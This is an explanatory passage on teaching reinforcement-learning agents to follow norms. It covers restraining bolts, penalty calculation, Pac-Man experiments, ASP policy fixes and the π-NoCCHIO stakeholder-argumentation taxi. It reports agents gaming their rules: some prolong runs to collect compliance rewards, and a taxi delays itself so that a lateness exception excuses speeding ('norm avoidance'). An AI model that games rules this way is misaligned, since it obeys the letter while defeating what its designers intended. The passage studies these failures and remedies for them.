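The original restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a formula. A conditional norm is naturally written as □(q → p), "whenever q holds, p holds", which is also true as long as q has never held. The agent therefore collects the reward at every step when the norm is inactive, and it can collect more by prolonging the run. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the researchers, gives the example of a car that must stop when there are pedestrians at a crossing. If the car earns points for satisfying this rule, it earns them wherever there are no pedestrians, and may delay reaching its destination to collect more.

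Neufeld and colleagues use a small map to prove that sometimes no size of reward works. The merchant starts among bandits, with a rock and a tree further along the road. It gets 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers to the market. A norm forbids taking wood. The merchant can also stay and keep trying to escape the bandits, but every attempt fails, and after 15 attempts the run ends with a loss of 50 points. The table gives the value of three plans with a discount factor of 0.9. In the middle column, the merchant also gets a reward r at every step where the compliance formula is true, while in the last column it instead loses r for a violation.

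| Plan | Rewarding compliance | Penalising violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sell only ore | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
| Sell ore and wood | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66r |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

The designer wants the merchant to sell only ore. With rewards, that plan beats selling both resources only if r is above 103.1 and beats staying with the bandits only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r works. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the main task. With penalties, staying with the bandits earns nothing extra, so any r above 103.1 works.

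Penalties can still make an agent stall if every route to its goal breaks a norm. In a later experiment, a merchant banned from dangerous areas had to cross one to reach the market. It circled near its home until time ran out.

In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues test the method on three sets of norms in the merchant game, with 5,000 training episodes each. Under the "pacifist" norms, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading its goods when bandits attack. It unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although the researchers had to force it to keep moving towards the market. When it was permitted to take wood if it had none, it took wood exactly once. When arriving after sundown carried a penalty of 50 points, it chose a shorter and less profitable route. These tests show that the formulas can guide learning on a small map,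 but the researchers had to find the penalties by trial and error.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replace trial and error with a calculation. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several goals and learns separate Q-values for each. Here, avoiding violations of each norm is one goal, and the merchant's trade is another. The designer ranks the norms, and the program finds the penalties:

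1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of penalties.
2. From these the program picks the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm. It breaks ties by the second norm, then the third, and by the merchant's earnings last.
3. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

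Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent respects the ranking if it learns optimally with these penalties. They also prove that, if the norms never conflict, some policy minimises violations of all of them at once. Both results concern the discounted count of violations.

In the main example, the merchant's top priority is to reach the market before sundown, followed by avoiding dangerous areas. The program sets the penalties at 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With these penalties, the merchant crosses the one dangerous area it cannot avoid and goes around the next, even though the route through it has more resources. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant is already rewarded for going to the market. The size of a penalty therefore depends on how much the merchant would gain by violating the norm, so a reader cannot infer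 the norms' ranking from their penalties.

For the pacifist norms, the program found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 points were enough, roughly half the values chosen by hand. Separate Q-values also let a designer switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero. In one test, the permission to take wood began only after 15 steps. The merchant took no wood from the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again.

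The drawback is that the first step can take a lot of time and memory. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the automata multiply the number of states. For the two norms in the main example, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, on a map far simpler than Pac-Man's maze.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) trains neural networks with normative restraining bolts for larger environments. It uses two common algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table of all states. PPO adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. Both receive 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the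 ghosts and the nearest food, along with the current state of each automaton.

The maze measures 5 by 18 cells and has 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The maximum score is 1,795, of which 800 points come from eating ghosts, so a player that eats none can score at most 995. The six norm bases combine four norms:

- The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows eating the blue ghost. With the vegan norm it makes a vegetarian player. (In the 2021 experiments, the vegetarian norm forbade eating the blue ghost.)
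- The hungry norm is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. It takes priority over the vegan norm.
- A contrary-to-duty obligation requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

Each row of the table averages the results of 20 separately trained players, which played 10,000 games each. The last two columns give violations per game. For vegetarians, only eating the orange ghost violates the ban.

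| Norm base | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | Hungry norm | Ban on eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 84.2% | 1,490 | 0.65 | 3.71 |
| None | PPO | 85.2% | 1,498 | 0.73 | 3.64 |
| Vegan | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | – | 0.009 |
| Vegan | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | – | 0.005 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | – | 0.053 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 87.7% | 963 | – | 0.024 |
| Hungry | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | 0.12 | – |
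| Hungry | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | 0.056 | – |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 0.41 | 0.093 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 0.036 | 1.03 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 89.4% | 1,223 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 86.4% | 1,194 | 0.048 | 0.40 |
| Hungry vegan, must stop | DQN | 77.4% | 856 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Hungry vegan, must stop | PPO | 90.0% | 1,030 | 0.033 | 1.10 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by more than 99% with both PPO and DQN. The hungry vegan player's norms conflict, so the best it can do is eat exactly one ghost per game. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts, and broke the hungry norm in fewer than 4% of games. PPO broke the duty to stop about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never broke it.

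DQN failed under the "hungry vegan" norms, winning only 18% of its games. The comparison isn't quite even, because Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties for each norm base using the algorithm that had done better in preliminary tests, in this case PPO. DQN did much better once the duty to stop was added. An extra duty shouldn't make the game easier, so the different penalties or unstable training probably explain the improvement.

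Under the vegetarian norms, PPO ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, against 1.90 for DQN, so it missed points that the norms allowed it to earn. Neufeld and colleagues think that it had trouble using the features they supplied to tell the ghosts apart.

They also trained DQN on images of the game. The vegan player ate about one ghost in 1,000 games, but players with conflicting norms did not learn to play well. The penalty for breaking the hungry norm arrives long after the missed opportunity, which made it hard for the network to learn the connection. The automata still received correct labels from the game. A robot would have to recognise what is true in each state, and its mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing penalties.

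### When the top norm is always at risk

The deep-learning version also gives up the strict ranking. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision that staying in the garage would avoid. Under a strict ranking, doing better on lesser norms can't make up for even a tiny increase in that risk, so the car never leaves the garage, ignoring its passengers and every norm that would require it to drive. Neufeld had observed something similar in 2022, when Pac-Man never left its starting cell under the strict lexicographic rule.

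Instead of a ranking alone, the designer now supplies a formula that scores whole policies:

average game score ÷ maximum score + the sum over all norms of b^w × the share of possible violations avoided

Here w is the norm's rank. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The number b determines how strict the ranking is. With b = 10, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a norm of rank 1 a weight of 10. For the same game score, a policy may break the rank-2 norm one percentage point more often if it breaks the rank-1 norm more than ten points less often. A very large b restores the strict ranking.

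A search program then tests penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. For each of 100 combinations, it trains five players, has them play 1,000 games each, and scores their policies. For the vegan norm, it selected a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth.

For the hungry vegetarian, a larger b slightly reduced violations of the hungry norm and greatly increased violations of the ban on eating the orange ghost. This supports the argument against strict rankings, though Neufeld and colleagues calculated these results from players already trained for b = 10 and did not run a new search for each value. The designer also has to choose b, which the strict ranking did not need.

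The search doesn't guarantee the best penalties either. With another set of penalties, the hungry vegetarian trained by DQN broke the hungry norm 0.078 times per game instead of 0.17, and the ban 0.052 times instead of 0.21. Its average score fell by only about 40 points. The search also takes a lot of computation, since training one player for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, and a full search trains 500 players.

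### Planning around a new norm

All versions of the restraining bolt shape the agent during training. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) addresses norms that appear after training. In its example, a self-driving car obeys all traffic rules but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. A new norm against such overtaking should take effect before anyone has time to retrain the car.

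They use answer-set programming (ASP), in which a designer writes rules that describe what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions. A policy fix changes the trained agent's choices as follows:

1. The planner receives the current state and the agent's own ranking of the available moves.
2. It generates possible sequences of the next k moves.
3. It checks each sequence against everything the environment might do in that time, such as every path a ghost could take.
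4. It chooses the sequence with the smallest penalty for violations in the worst case, and among equals the one closest to the agent's own preferences.
5. The agent makes the first move, and the planner starts again.

To save time, the planner can ignore everything outside a window of radius r around the agent. The experiments used a variant that weighs violations against the agent's preferences, so that the agent would not get stuck when every plan included a violation.

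With k = 1 and a large enough window, the method amounts to Neufeld's normative supervisor, so the experiments show what looking further ahead adds. In one experiment, the agent has to reach a target on a 100 by 100 grid without trampling plants or frogs. The original agent killed 4.0 plants and 2.8 frogs per game. With r = 3, looking one move ahead reduced this to 2.0 plants and 1.2 frogs, and looking six moves ahead reduced it to 0.9 and 0.6. The longer plans took 1.4 seconds per move instead of 0.3. Widening the window to r = 5 raised the time to 6.5 seconds without saving more plants or frogs.

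In Pac-Man, looking ahead mainly helped the player survive. In a large maze with four ghosts, the player without the norm ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81% of its games. With the vegan norm and one move of lookahead (r = 3), it ate 0.07 ghosts per game but won only 76%. With six moves of lookahead and r = 5, it ate 0.03 and won 88%. The planner took at most 54 milliseconds on average, which was fast enough for the game.

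Adam and Eiter also tested a network router that decides which files to keep in its memory. The new norms required it to drop news items after 10 time steps and to keep government content for at least 20. In the busiest of five scenarios, violations fell from 2,352 to 128 for news and from 99 to 0 for government content, while the number of requests the router could serve from memory fell from 10 to 7. In another scenario, so much government content arrived that the memory filled up, and the planner could only reduce violations of the government content norm from 95 to 88.

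Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, build policy fixes into the training of neural networks. Neufeld and colleagues compare their 2026 results with those that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported for both methods:

| Method | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | Vegan | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | Vegan | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
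| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | Vegetarian | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | Vegetarian | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

For the vegan norm, the restraining bolts had both the fewest violations and the highest scores. For the vegetarian norm, DQN scored more than OFTEN-DEEPRL but committed more violations, while PPO committed slightly fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL but scored much less. The restraining bolts were trained for more steps, although each step of the planning methods takes considerably longer.

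Both planning methods need a model of the environment written as ASP rules, whereas a restraining bolt needs only the labels and the violation formulas. The planners also handle only maintenance obligations, so they could not enforce the hungry norm or the merchant's deadline at sundown. However, a policy fix works on an agent that has already finished training. Adam and Eiter propose it as a way to keep the agent in operation until its designers have trained a new policy.

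## Stakeholder models arguing over a simulated taxi's violations

Neufeld's supervisor, the restraining bolts and the policy fixes each work from a single list of norms, so somebody has to settle every exception in advance. That is difficult when the people affected disagree. A taxi company may want its cars to stop on the road whenever a customer is waiting, while the police accept this only if there is nowhere to park. π-NoCCHIO, an architecture that Alcaraz presented in March 2026, keeps a separate model of each stakeholder and uses formal argumentation to decide, state by state, whether an exception defeats a norm. A reinforcement learning agent then trains on the verdicts. (In the name, π is the usual symbol for a policy and "No" stands for "normative".)

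The learning part comes from Neufeld's norm-guided agent. The rest adapts two other designs, Jiminy and AJAR.

### Jiminy's three stages

Jiminy is an advisor for autonomous devices, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, illustrate it with a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It contains a model of each of three stakeholders:

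- The parents' norms classify smoking marijuana as bad behaviour, require the home to tell them about bad behaviour, and forbid it to call the police once they know.
- The manufacturer's norms require the home to do good to its customers, and therefore not to report them unless the law demands it.
- The law's norms classify the smoking as illegal and require the home to report illegal behaviour to the police.

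The family's model also includes the teenager's argument that smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal. This argument is defeated by a sensor reading that indicates recreational smoking. That leaves the law's argument in conflict with those of the parents and the manufacturer, and the grounded extension includes neither side's arguments. To break the tie, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments. If legality ranks highest, one of their two rules for comparing sets of values favours calling the police, while the other leaves the tie in place.

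Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, give a fuller procedure with three stages:

1. Jiminy compares the arguments that each stakeholder's norms produce separately. The conflict may disappear at this point, as the teenager's objection did.
2. If it doesn't, Jiminy combines the norms of all the stakeholders, so that one stakeholder's norms can fill gaps in another's. In the smart home, for instance, the manufacturer's norm against reporting customers makes an exception for legal duties, and only the law's model specifies what those duties are.
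3. If the conflict remains, Jiminy applies rules that determine which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context.

The device runs this procedure before acting, and only in ethically sensitive situations where the stakeholders' norms do not agree. For example, if a hospital's control system detects ordinary smoke and every stakeholder's norms favour sounding the fire alarm, Jiminy recommends the alarm without further reasoning.

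Alcaraz finds several obstacles to using Jiminy with a learning agent. Jiminy approves actions in advance, so it cannot learn from their consequences, and it is short-sighted, like Neufeld's supervisor. Its reasoning takes a lot of computation and has to run on the device in real time. The quick check for sensitive situations is meant to reduce that computation, but it is unclear how a program could make the check without doing the reasoning. The stakeholders' models are also stored on the device, where others could read or alter them, so a manufacturer that wants to protect trade secrets might leave relevant arguments out of its model.

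### AJAR's judges

*AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order, so the learning agent acts first and a set of judges then evaluates the result. The judges assess moral values rather than norms, and the method was first applied to distributing energy in a smart grid.

Each judge covers one value and has a graph of arguments. Some arguments support the conclusion that the agent respected the value, some oppose it, and some are neutral. For the value of environmental sustainability, "low gas emissions" is a supporting argument and "high gas emissions" an opposing one. "Not often activated" is neutral, but it attacks "high gas emissions". After each action, the judge keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold in the current state, computes the grounded extension and turns it into a score. One possible formula is

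score = pros ÷ (pros + cons)

where pros and cons are the numbers of accepted arguments on each side. If both numbers are zero, the score is ½. A device with high emissions and nothing in its favour scores 0. If it seldom runs, the neutral argument defeats the objection, and the score rises to ½. A further function combines the scores of all the judges with the agent's reward for its task, and the agent learns from the combined number.

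Combining them in this way lets a large enough task reward make up for a bad score. Alcaraz accepts such compromises in ethics but not for norms, which the agent has to follow however much reward it could gain by breaking them. The choice of combining function is largely arbitrary. Also, because each value has only one judge, nobody can contest that judge's arguments.

### From a state to a verdict

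π-NoCCHIO takes the separate stakeholder models from Jiminy, where they are called avatars, and the practice of judging after the action from AJAR. The arguments have a different subject, however. In Jiminy they concern what the device should do next, and in π-NoCCHIO they concern whether a norm binds in the state that the agent has just reached. A component called the judge goes through the following steps for each norm:

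1. *Extract the facts.* The judge turns the raw state into a list of true statements. This can be as simple as adding "speeding" when the speed exceeds the limit. For camera images, the designer could use a classifier or a language model.
2. *Build each stakeholder's arguments.* Every avatar has constitutive norms that turn facts into arguments. For example, the police avatar derives the argument "parking spot near" when there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. The norm itself is also an argument, and is present whenever its condition holds.
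3. *Merge the graphs.* The judge pools the arguments and attacks that the avatars consider relevant to this norm.
4. *Compute the grounded extension.* If it contains the norm, the norm binds.
5. *Break ties by rank.* Mutual attacks can leave the norm undecided. For two arguments that attack each other, the judge then looks up which stakeholders consider each one relevant. If one argument has a stakeholder who outranks all of the other's, the judge deletes the attack on that argument. A norm that is still undecided after this does not bind.
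6. *Report the verdict.* The judge returns −1 if the agent has not complied and the norm binds, and 0 otherwise.

In step 5, an unresolved tie favors the agent. If the highest-ranked stakeholder considers both conflicting arguments relevant, no stakeholder outranks it to break the tie, so the judge reports no violation.

Rank matters only in ties, so low-ranked stakeholders have more power than a designer might expect. If the taxi company's avatar contains an exception that no argument attacks, the exception defeats the norm even if the police rank above the company. The police avatar therefore needs a counterargument to every exception the company might include. Real stakeholders could answer each other's points in a discussion, but the avatars contribute all their arguments at once. Alcaraz calls this exchange "pretty naive" and suggests replacing it with formal dialogue games, in which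 the parties choose which arguments to make and when.

### A taxi beside free parking

In Alcaraz's main example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road at 16:23. It is on duty until 19:00, it has no passenger, and a customer has asked it to stop. An almost empty car park is beside it. One norm, F(stop | on_road), forbids stopping on the road, and another, F(speeding), forbids exceeding the speed limit.

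The judge handles the ban on stopping as follows:

1. The taxi is on the road, so the norm is active. The taxi has stopped, so it is not complying.
2. The company's avatar contributes the argument "the vehicle is a taxi", which attacks the norm. This is the exception that lets taxis stop briefly for customers.
3. The police avatar contributes "parking spot near", which attacks the taxi exception.
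4. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so it is accepted. It defeats the taxi exception, and the norm is reinstated.
5. The taxi is in non-compliance with a norm that binds, so the judge returns −1.

For the speed limit, the company's avatar argues that there is no traffic, but the police avatar defeats this by arguing that cities allow no exceptions, so the limit also applies. A stationary taxi complies with it, so the judge returns 0, which leaves the total for this state at −1.

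Small changes to the facts lead to different verdicts on the ban on stopping:

| Situation of the stopped taxi | Accepted arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| On duty, parking nearby | Parking spot near; the norm | Violation |
| On duty, no parking nearby | The vehicle is a taxi | Non-compliance without violation |
| Off duty, no parking nearby | Not in service; the norm | Violation |
| On duty, no parking nearby, on a high-speed road | High-speed road; the norm | Violation |

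In the third row, the company provides the argument that defeats the taxi exception, because it claims the exception only for taxis in service. In the other two violations, the police provide that argument. The verdicts also depend on the exact cut-offs in the avatars. If the car park had nine free spaces instead of ten, the police avatar would not produce the parking argument, and the taxi would have committed no violation.

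### Choosing between four actions

Like Neufeld's norm-guided agent, the taxi learns separate Q-values for reward and for violations. Its violation signal is more detailed than Neufeld's −1 for any forbidden action because the judge adds up its verdicts over all the norms, so an action that breaks two norms receives a signal of −2. A designer can also give the norms different weights, or keep a separate signal for each norm and rank them.

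Alcaraz rejects two ways of combining both signals into one number. Subtracting a penalty from the reward fails if the reward has no upper limit, since a large enough reward will always outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would raise a negative reward to zero, and it would make two violations no worse than one.

Suppose the trained taxi now has to pick up a customer who is standing nearby. The pickup earns 100 points, and every time step that the customer waits costs 1 point. The speed limit is 50 kph, and there is free parking a short drive away. The taxi has these estimates:

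| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | +100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | +40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | +60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | +80 | −1 |

Under the strict lexicographic rule, the taxi keeps only the two actions with no expected violations. Of these, driving at 50 kph has the higher reward because the taxi reaches the parking spot sooner. If both legal speeds were unavailable, the other two actions would tie at one violation each, and the taxi would stop on the road because that earns 100 points.

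The taxi needs the judge only during training. Afterwards the designer can remove the avatars, so the deployed taxi contains neither the company's nor the police's arguments. This answers the privacy objection to Jiminy and moves the computationally demanding reasoning off the vehicle. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars and compute which norms were binding at the time. Alcaraz suggests they should need a warrant to do so.

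The drawback of π-NoCCHIO is that its norms are fixed once training ends. A designer can change the norms in Neufeld's supervisor without changing the agent, but a taxi trained by π-NoCCHIO has to be retrained. After training, a human operator can only switch existing norms on or off. For each norm that can be switched, the designer adds a label to the agent's state with the value "on", "off" or "none", and sets it at random during training. Each label triples the number of states the agent has to learn about. An attacker could also manipulate the labels, so Alcaraz proposes leaving the most sensitive norms without one.

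### Selection with a tolerance margin

Alcaraz also proposes a looser version of the strict rule, called δ-lexicographic selection. It keeps every action whose expected violation score is within a margin δ of the best available, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose action a has a violation score of 0 and an expected reward of 10, action b has −1 and 20, and action c has −0.2 and 15. The strict rule picks a. With δ = 0.3, a and c remain, and the agent picks c.

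Neufeld's threshold was fixed, so if every action falls below it, the agent reverts to the strict rule. The margin δ moves with the best available action, so it also has an effect in states where some violation is unavoidable. A margin also protects against estimates that have not fully converged, since under the strict rule a difference of 0.001 between two actions eliminates one.

The size of the margin strongly affects what the taxi does. In the example with the waiting customer, δ = 1 would allow all four actions, and the taxi would stop on the road. The margin applies separately at each step, so it limits how much worse each choice may be but not the agent's total number of violations.

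### Four experiments on a small grid

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each of which is road, pavement or wall. The taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a building, which earns 100 points and ends the game. It loses 1 point for every move, or half a point if it drives fast, and 10 points for hitting a wall. It can collect the passenger on the road or at a parking spot, but it loses 5 more points at a parking spot because the passenger has to walk there. The game restarts after 60 moves.

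Three norms apply:

- Driving on the pavement is forbidden, without exceptions.
- Driving fast is forbidden. A taxi with a passenger in the evening counts as late, which defeats this norm, but the exception does not hold in the city.
- Stopping on the road is forbidden. Taxis are exempt unless they are out of service or near a parking spot.

Training took 2,000,000 steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop. The table shows how the trained agents behaved in four versions of the game.

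| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic game | Reward of 77, against an optimum of 79 without violations |
| Taxi-B | No time cost while the taxi is empty, and a bonus for each pickup | Optimal reward of 140.5, no violations |
| Taxi-C | With a probability of 10%, an override enforces the speed limit despite any exception | The agent obeyed the limit when the override was on |
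| Taxi-D | A short cut leads across one pavement cell | The strict agent kept to the road, and an agent with δ = 1 took the short cut |

The agent falls two points short in Taxi-A because its state shows the time only in blocks of five moves. It therefore cannot detect when morning is about to turn into day, and it takes a step back before picking up its passenger.

In Taxi-B, the average reward and the number of violations both fell early in training. The agent had first discovered the passenger on the road and then learned that stopping there was a violation. Its reward recovered once it found the parking spot. Under the final policy, the agent also waits for evening, when lateness excuses fast driving.

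Taxi-C tests only one kind of override, in which the simulated operator enforced a norm that an exception would otherwise have defeated. The operator never switched off a binding norm. In Taxi-D, the tolerant agent earned more than the strict one and committed one violation, as intended.

These results show that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but they provide little evidence of how well the argumentation handles real disagreement. The largest of the three graphs has only four arguments, and none of the three contains a mutual attack, so the grounded extension always reaches a decision and the ranking of stakeholders is never used. Alcaraz wrote all the norms, exceptions and attacks by hand, for a grid in which the facts are known exactly. The taxi's moves also have predictable effects, although handling uncertain outcomes was one reason for choosing reinforcement learning over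 Jiminy.

The experiments also compare the strict and tolerant agents only with each other, not with Neufeld's agent, AJAR, or an ordinary agent that ignores the norms. On a grid this simple, a designer could replace the three graphs with a few conditional rules and get the same violation signal. A comparison would need norms where the stakeholders' exceptions conflict in ways nobody had worked out beforehand.

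Computing time is less of a concern. For a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, computing the grounded extension took 6 milliseconds on average. At that rate, judging one norm at each of 2,000,000 steps would add a little over three hours to training. A program could save much of this time by storing the verdicts for combinations of facts it has already evaluated.

### Learning the exceptions from data

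A company can pay an expert to write its avatar, but most private users have neither the time nor the training to write their own. Alcaraz proposes ARIA ("Argumentative Rule Induction A-star"), an algorithm that learns an argumentation graph from records of how people behaved. The norm must already be known, either from the designer or from a separate program that detects norms in data. ARIA then searches for the circumstances in which people treat the norm as not applying.

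Each record lists the features of a situation and whether the person performed the action. ARIA divides continuous measurements into intervals and turns every combination of a feature and a value, such as "safety = high", into a possible argument. It adds an argument for the decision, called the target, and a helper argument that can attack only the target. An argument that attacks the helper therefore defends the target. To make a prediction, the program keeps the arguments that are true of the case, computes the grounded extension, and predicts the action if the target is in it.

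The search for a good graph goes as follows:

1. Start with a graph that contains only the target.
2. Generate its neighbours, which are the graphs that differ from it by one attack. Self-attacks, mutual attacks and longer cycles are excluded, because the grounded extension handles them poorly.
3. Score each graph by its number of wrong predictions on the training data, plus a fraction smaller than one that grows with the number of attacks. A graph with fewer errors always wins, and among equals the one with fewer attacks wins.
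4. Continue from the best graph not yet explored, until a graph makes no errors or the program reaches its limit on iterations.

One variant, n-ARIA, adds arguments that are present when a fact is missing. This lets a graph express conditions such as "exactly one of these two things is true", which the basic version cannot. The other, Bipolar, lets arguments support as well as attack each other.

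Alcaraz compared all three with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method, training each on 70% of the data and testing it on the rest. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

| Data | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
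| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

Over all six data sets, ARIA averages 91.5% and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without that data set, the SVM averages 95.9%, Bipolar 95.5% and ARIA 93.9%. The SVM's score on the heart disease data, 57.8%, is so far below its others that the test's set-up may be responsible, but Alcaraz does not discuss it. The results suggest that ARIA is around two percentage points less accurate than the SVM but produces a graph that people can read. The variants of ARIA are slower and do not clearly improve on it. Bipolar sometimes took three times as long as n-ARIA, which was itself much slower than ARIA.

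A test on moral judgments comes closer to ARIA's purpose. It uses 200 cases based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test data. In one case, the car can save either two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. The graph selects saving the two, and the accepted arguments for this choice are that they were crossing legally and that the number of children is the same in both groups.

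Even here the data record choices between two outcomes, not norms with exceptions. Alcaraz did not use ARIA to build an avatar for the taxi, so no experiment has run the whole pipeline from behavioural data to a trained agent. Learning from behaviour is also risky because people break norms as well as making exceptions to them. If the drivers in the data regularly park on the pavement when they are late, ARIA cannot distinguish these violations from exceptions, and it will record lateness as an exception. Alcaraz also warns that the data may mix groups of people who disagree about when a norm applies, and ARIA would fit a single graph to all of them.

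## Agents that escape norms by changing the situation

In the Taxi-B version of Alcaraz's grid game, the trained taxi commits no violations, but it waits until evening to collect its passenger because lateness then excuses fast driving. Evening begins at move 15, and an empty taxi loses no points by waiting. The taxi earns 145 points for the pickup and delivery and loses 4.5 for driving time, for a total reward of 140.5. Fast driving halves the points lost per move, so waiting saves the taxi at most 4.5 points.

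The speed limit does not bind a late taxi, so the judge in π-NoCCHIO correctly reports no violation, even if the taxi made itself late on purpose. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, where an agent follows the letter of a norm but gets around its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. It can occur wherever a norm's status depends on the state and the agent can influence that state.

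*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) presents the problem with test cases and possible remedies, and Alcaraz's thesis develops both. Alcaraz traces the idea to 1990s work in deontic logic, including an example about rules for holiday cottages. If the rules ban fences except for dog owners, a cottage owner who wants a fence can buy a dog. People behaved similarly during the Covid lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose partly because dog owners could go out for walks. But someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. A definition of norm avoidance has to distinguish these owners from people who got a dog to get around the lockdown, even though both groups took the same walks.

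### When an exception is an excuse

Alcaraz defines avoidance for a single transition, in which an agent takes an action in one state and arrives in another. The transition is norm avoidant if the norm is defeated, the agent does not comply with it, and neither of these excuses applies:

- *Outside cause.* Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no path to the agent's goal complies with it.
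- *Another goal.* The agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm undefeated.

The thesis words this more strictly, calling a transition avoidant if "at least one" of the two conditions fails. Both conditions would then have to hold to excuse an agent, and a car that drives around an obstacle it did not create would count as avoiding the norm. But how the thesis classifies its test cases fits only the reading in which one condition is enough.

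Suppose a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. If it deliberately waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, falls behind, and then speeds to make up the time, it is clearly avoiding the norm. It has no excuse, because it caused the delay itself and could have arrived on time at a legal speed if it had left on time.

A self-driving car that finds the road blocked is an innocent case. It may use the pavement only if the road is completely blocked and there is no other route to its destination. In that case, the car is excused because the cause is external and the car did not put the obstacle there.

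A household device in a local energy network is a borderline case. It may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from the shared local pool. The device avoids the norm if it takes slightly less so that it can buy cheap energy, store it and use it when prices rise. It might instead take less to leave some energy for its neighbours, and then buy from the grid. The second excuse applies here if the designer has listed helping the neighbours as a goal. Alcaraz believes the device should do both but accepts that others may disagree. The definition would also excuse a device that leaves its neighbours just enough to qualify for the exception.

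The list of goals takes the place of a motive. Alcaraz argues that this is easier with machines than with people, because people can lie about why they adopted a dog, while artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions. Artificial agents also have no rights, so a designer may demand that they behave ideally and not just permissibly.

The definition leaves out agents that prevent a norm from becoming active. Heathhedge's duty to repair an engine begins when it receives an order, so it would never have the duty if it refused all orders. A broader definition would have to distinguish such conduct from behaviour the norm is meant to encourage, such as driving around a zone that charges for entry.

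### Tracking who defeated the norm

To avoid such transitions, an agent needs information that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide. Alcaraz adds three signals to the Markov decision process. For each norm, C is −1 if the agent has not complied and D is −1 if the norm is defeated. Otherwise they are 0. For each goal, G is 1 when the agent reaches it. Violations follow from the first two signals:

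V = min(0, C − D)

When a late tram speeds, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. When a punctual tram speeds, C is −1 and D is 0, so V is −1.

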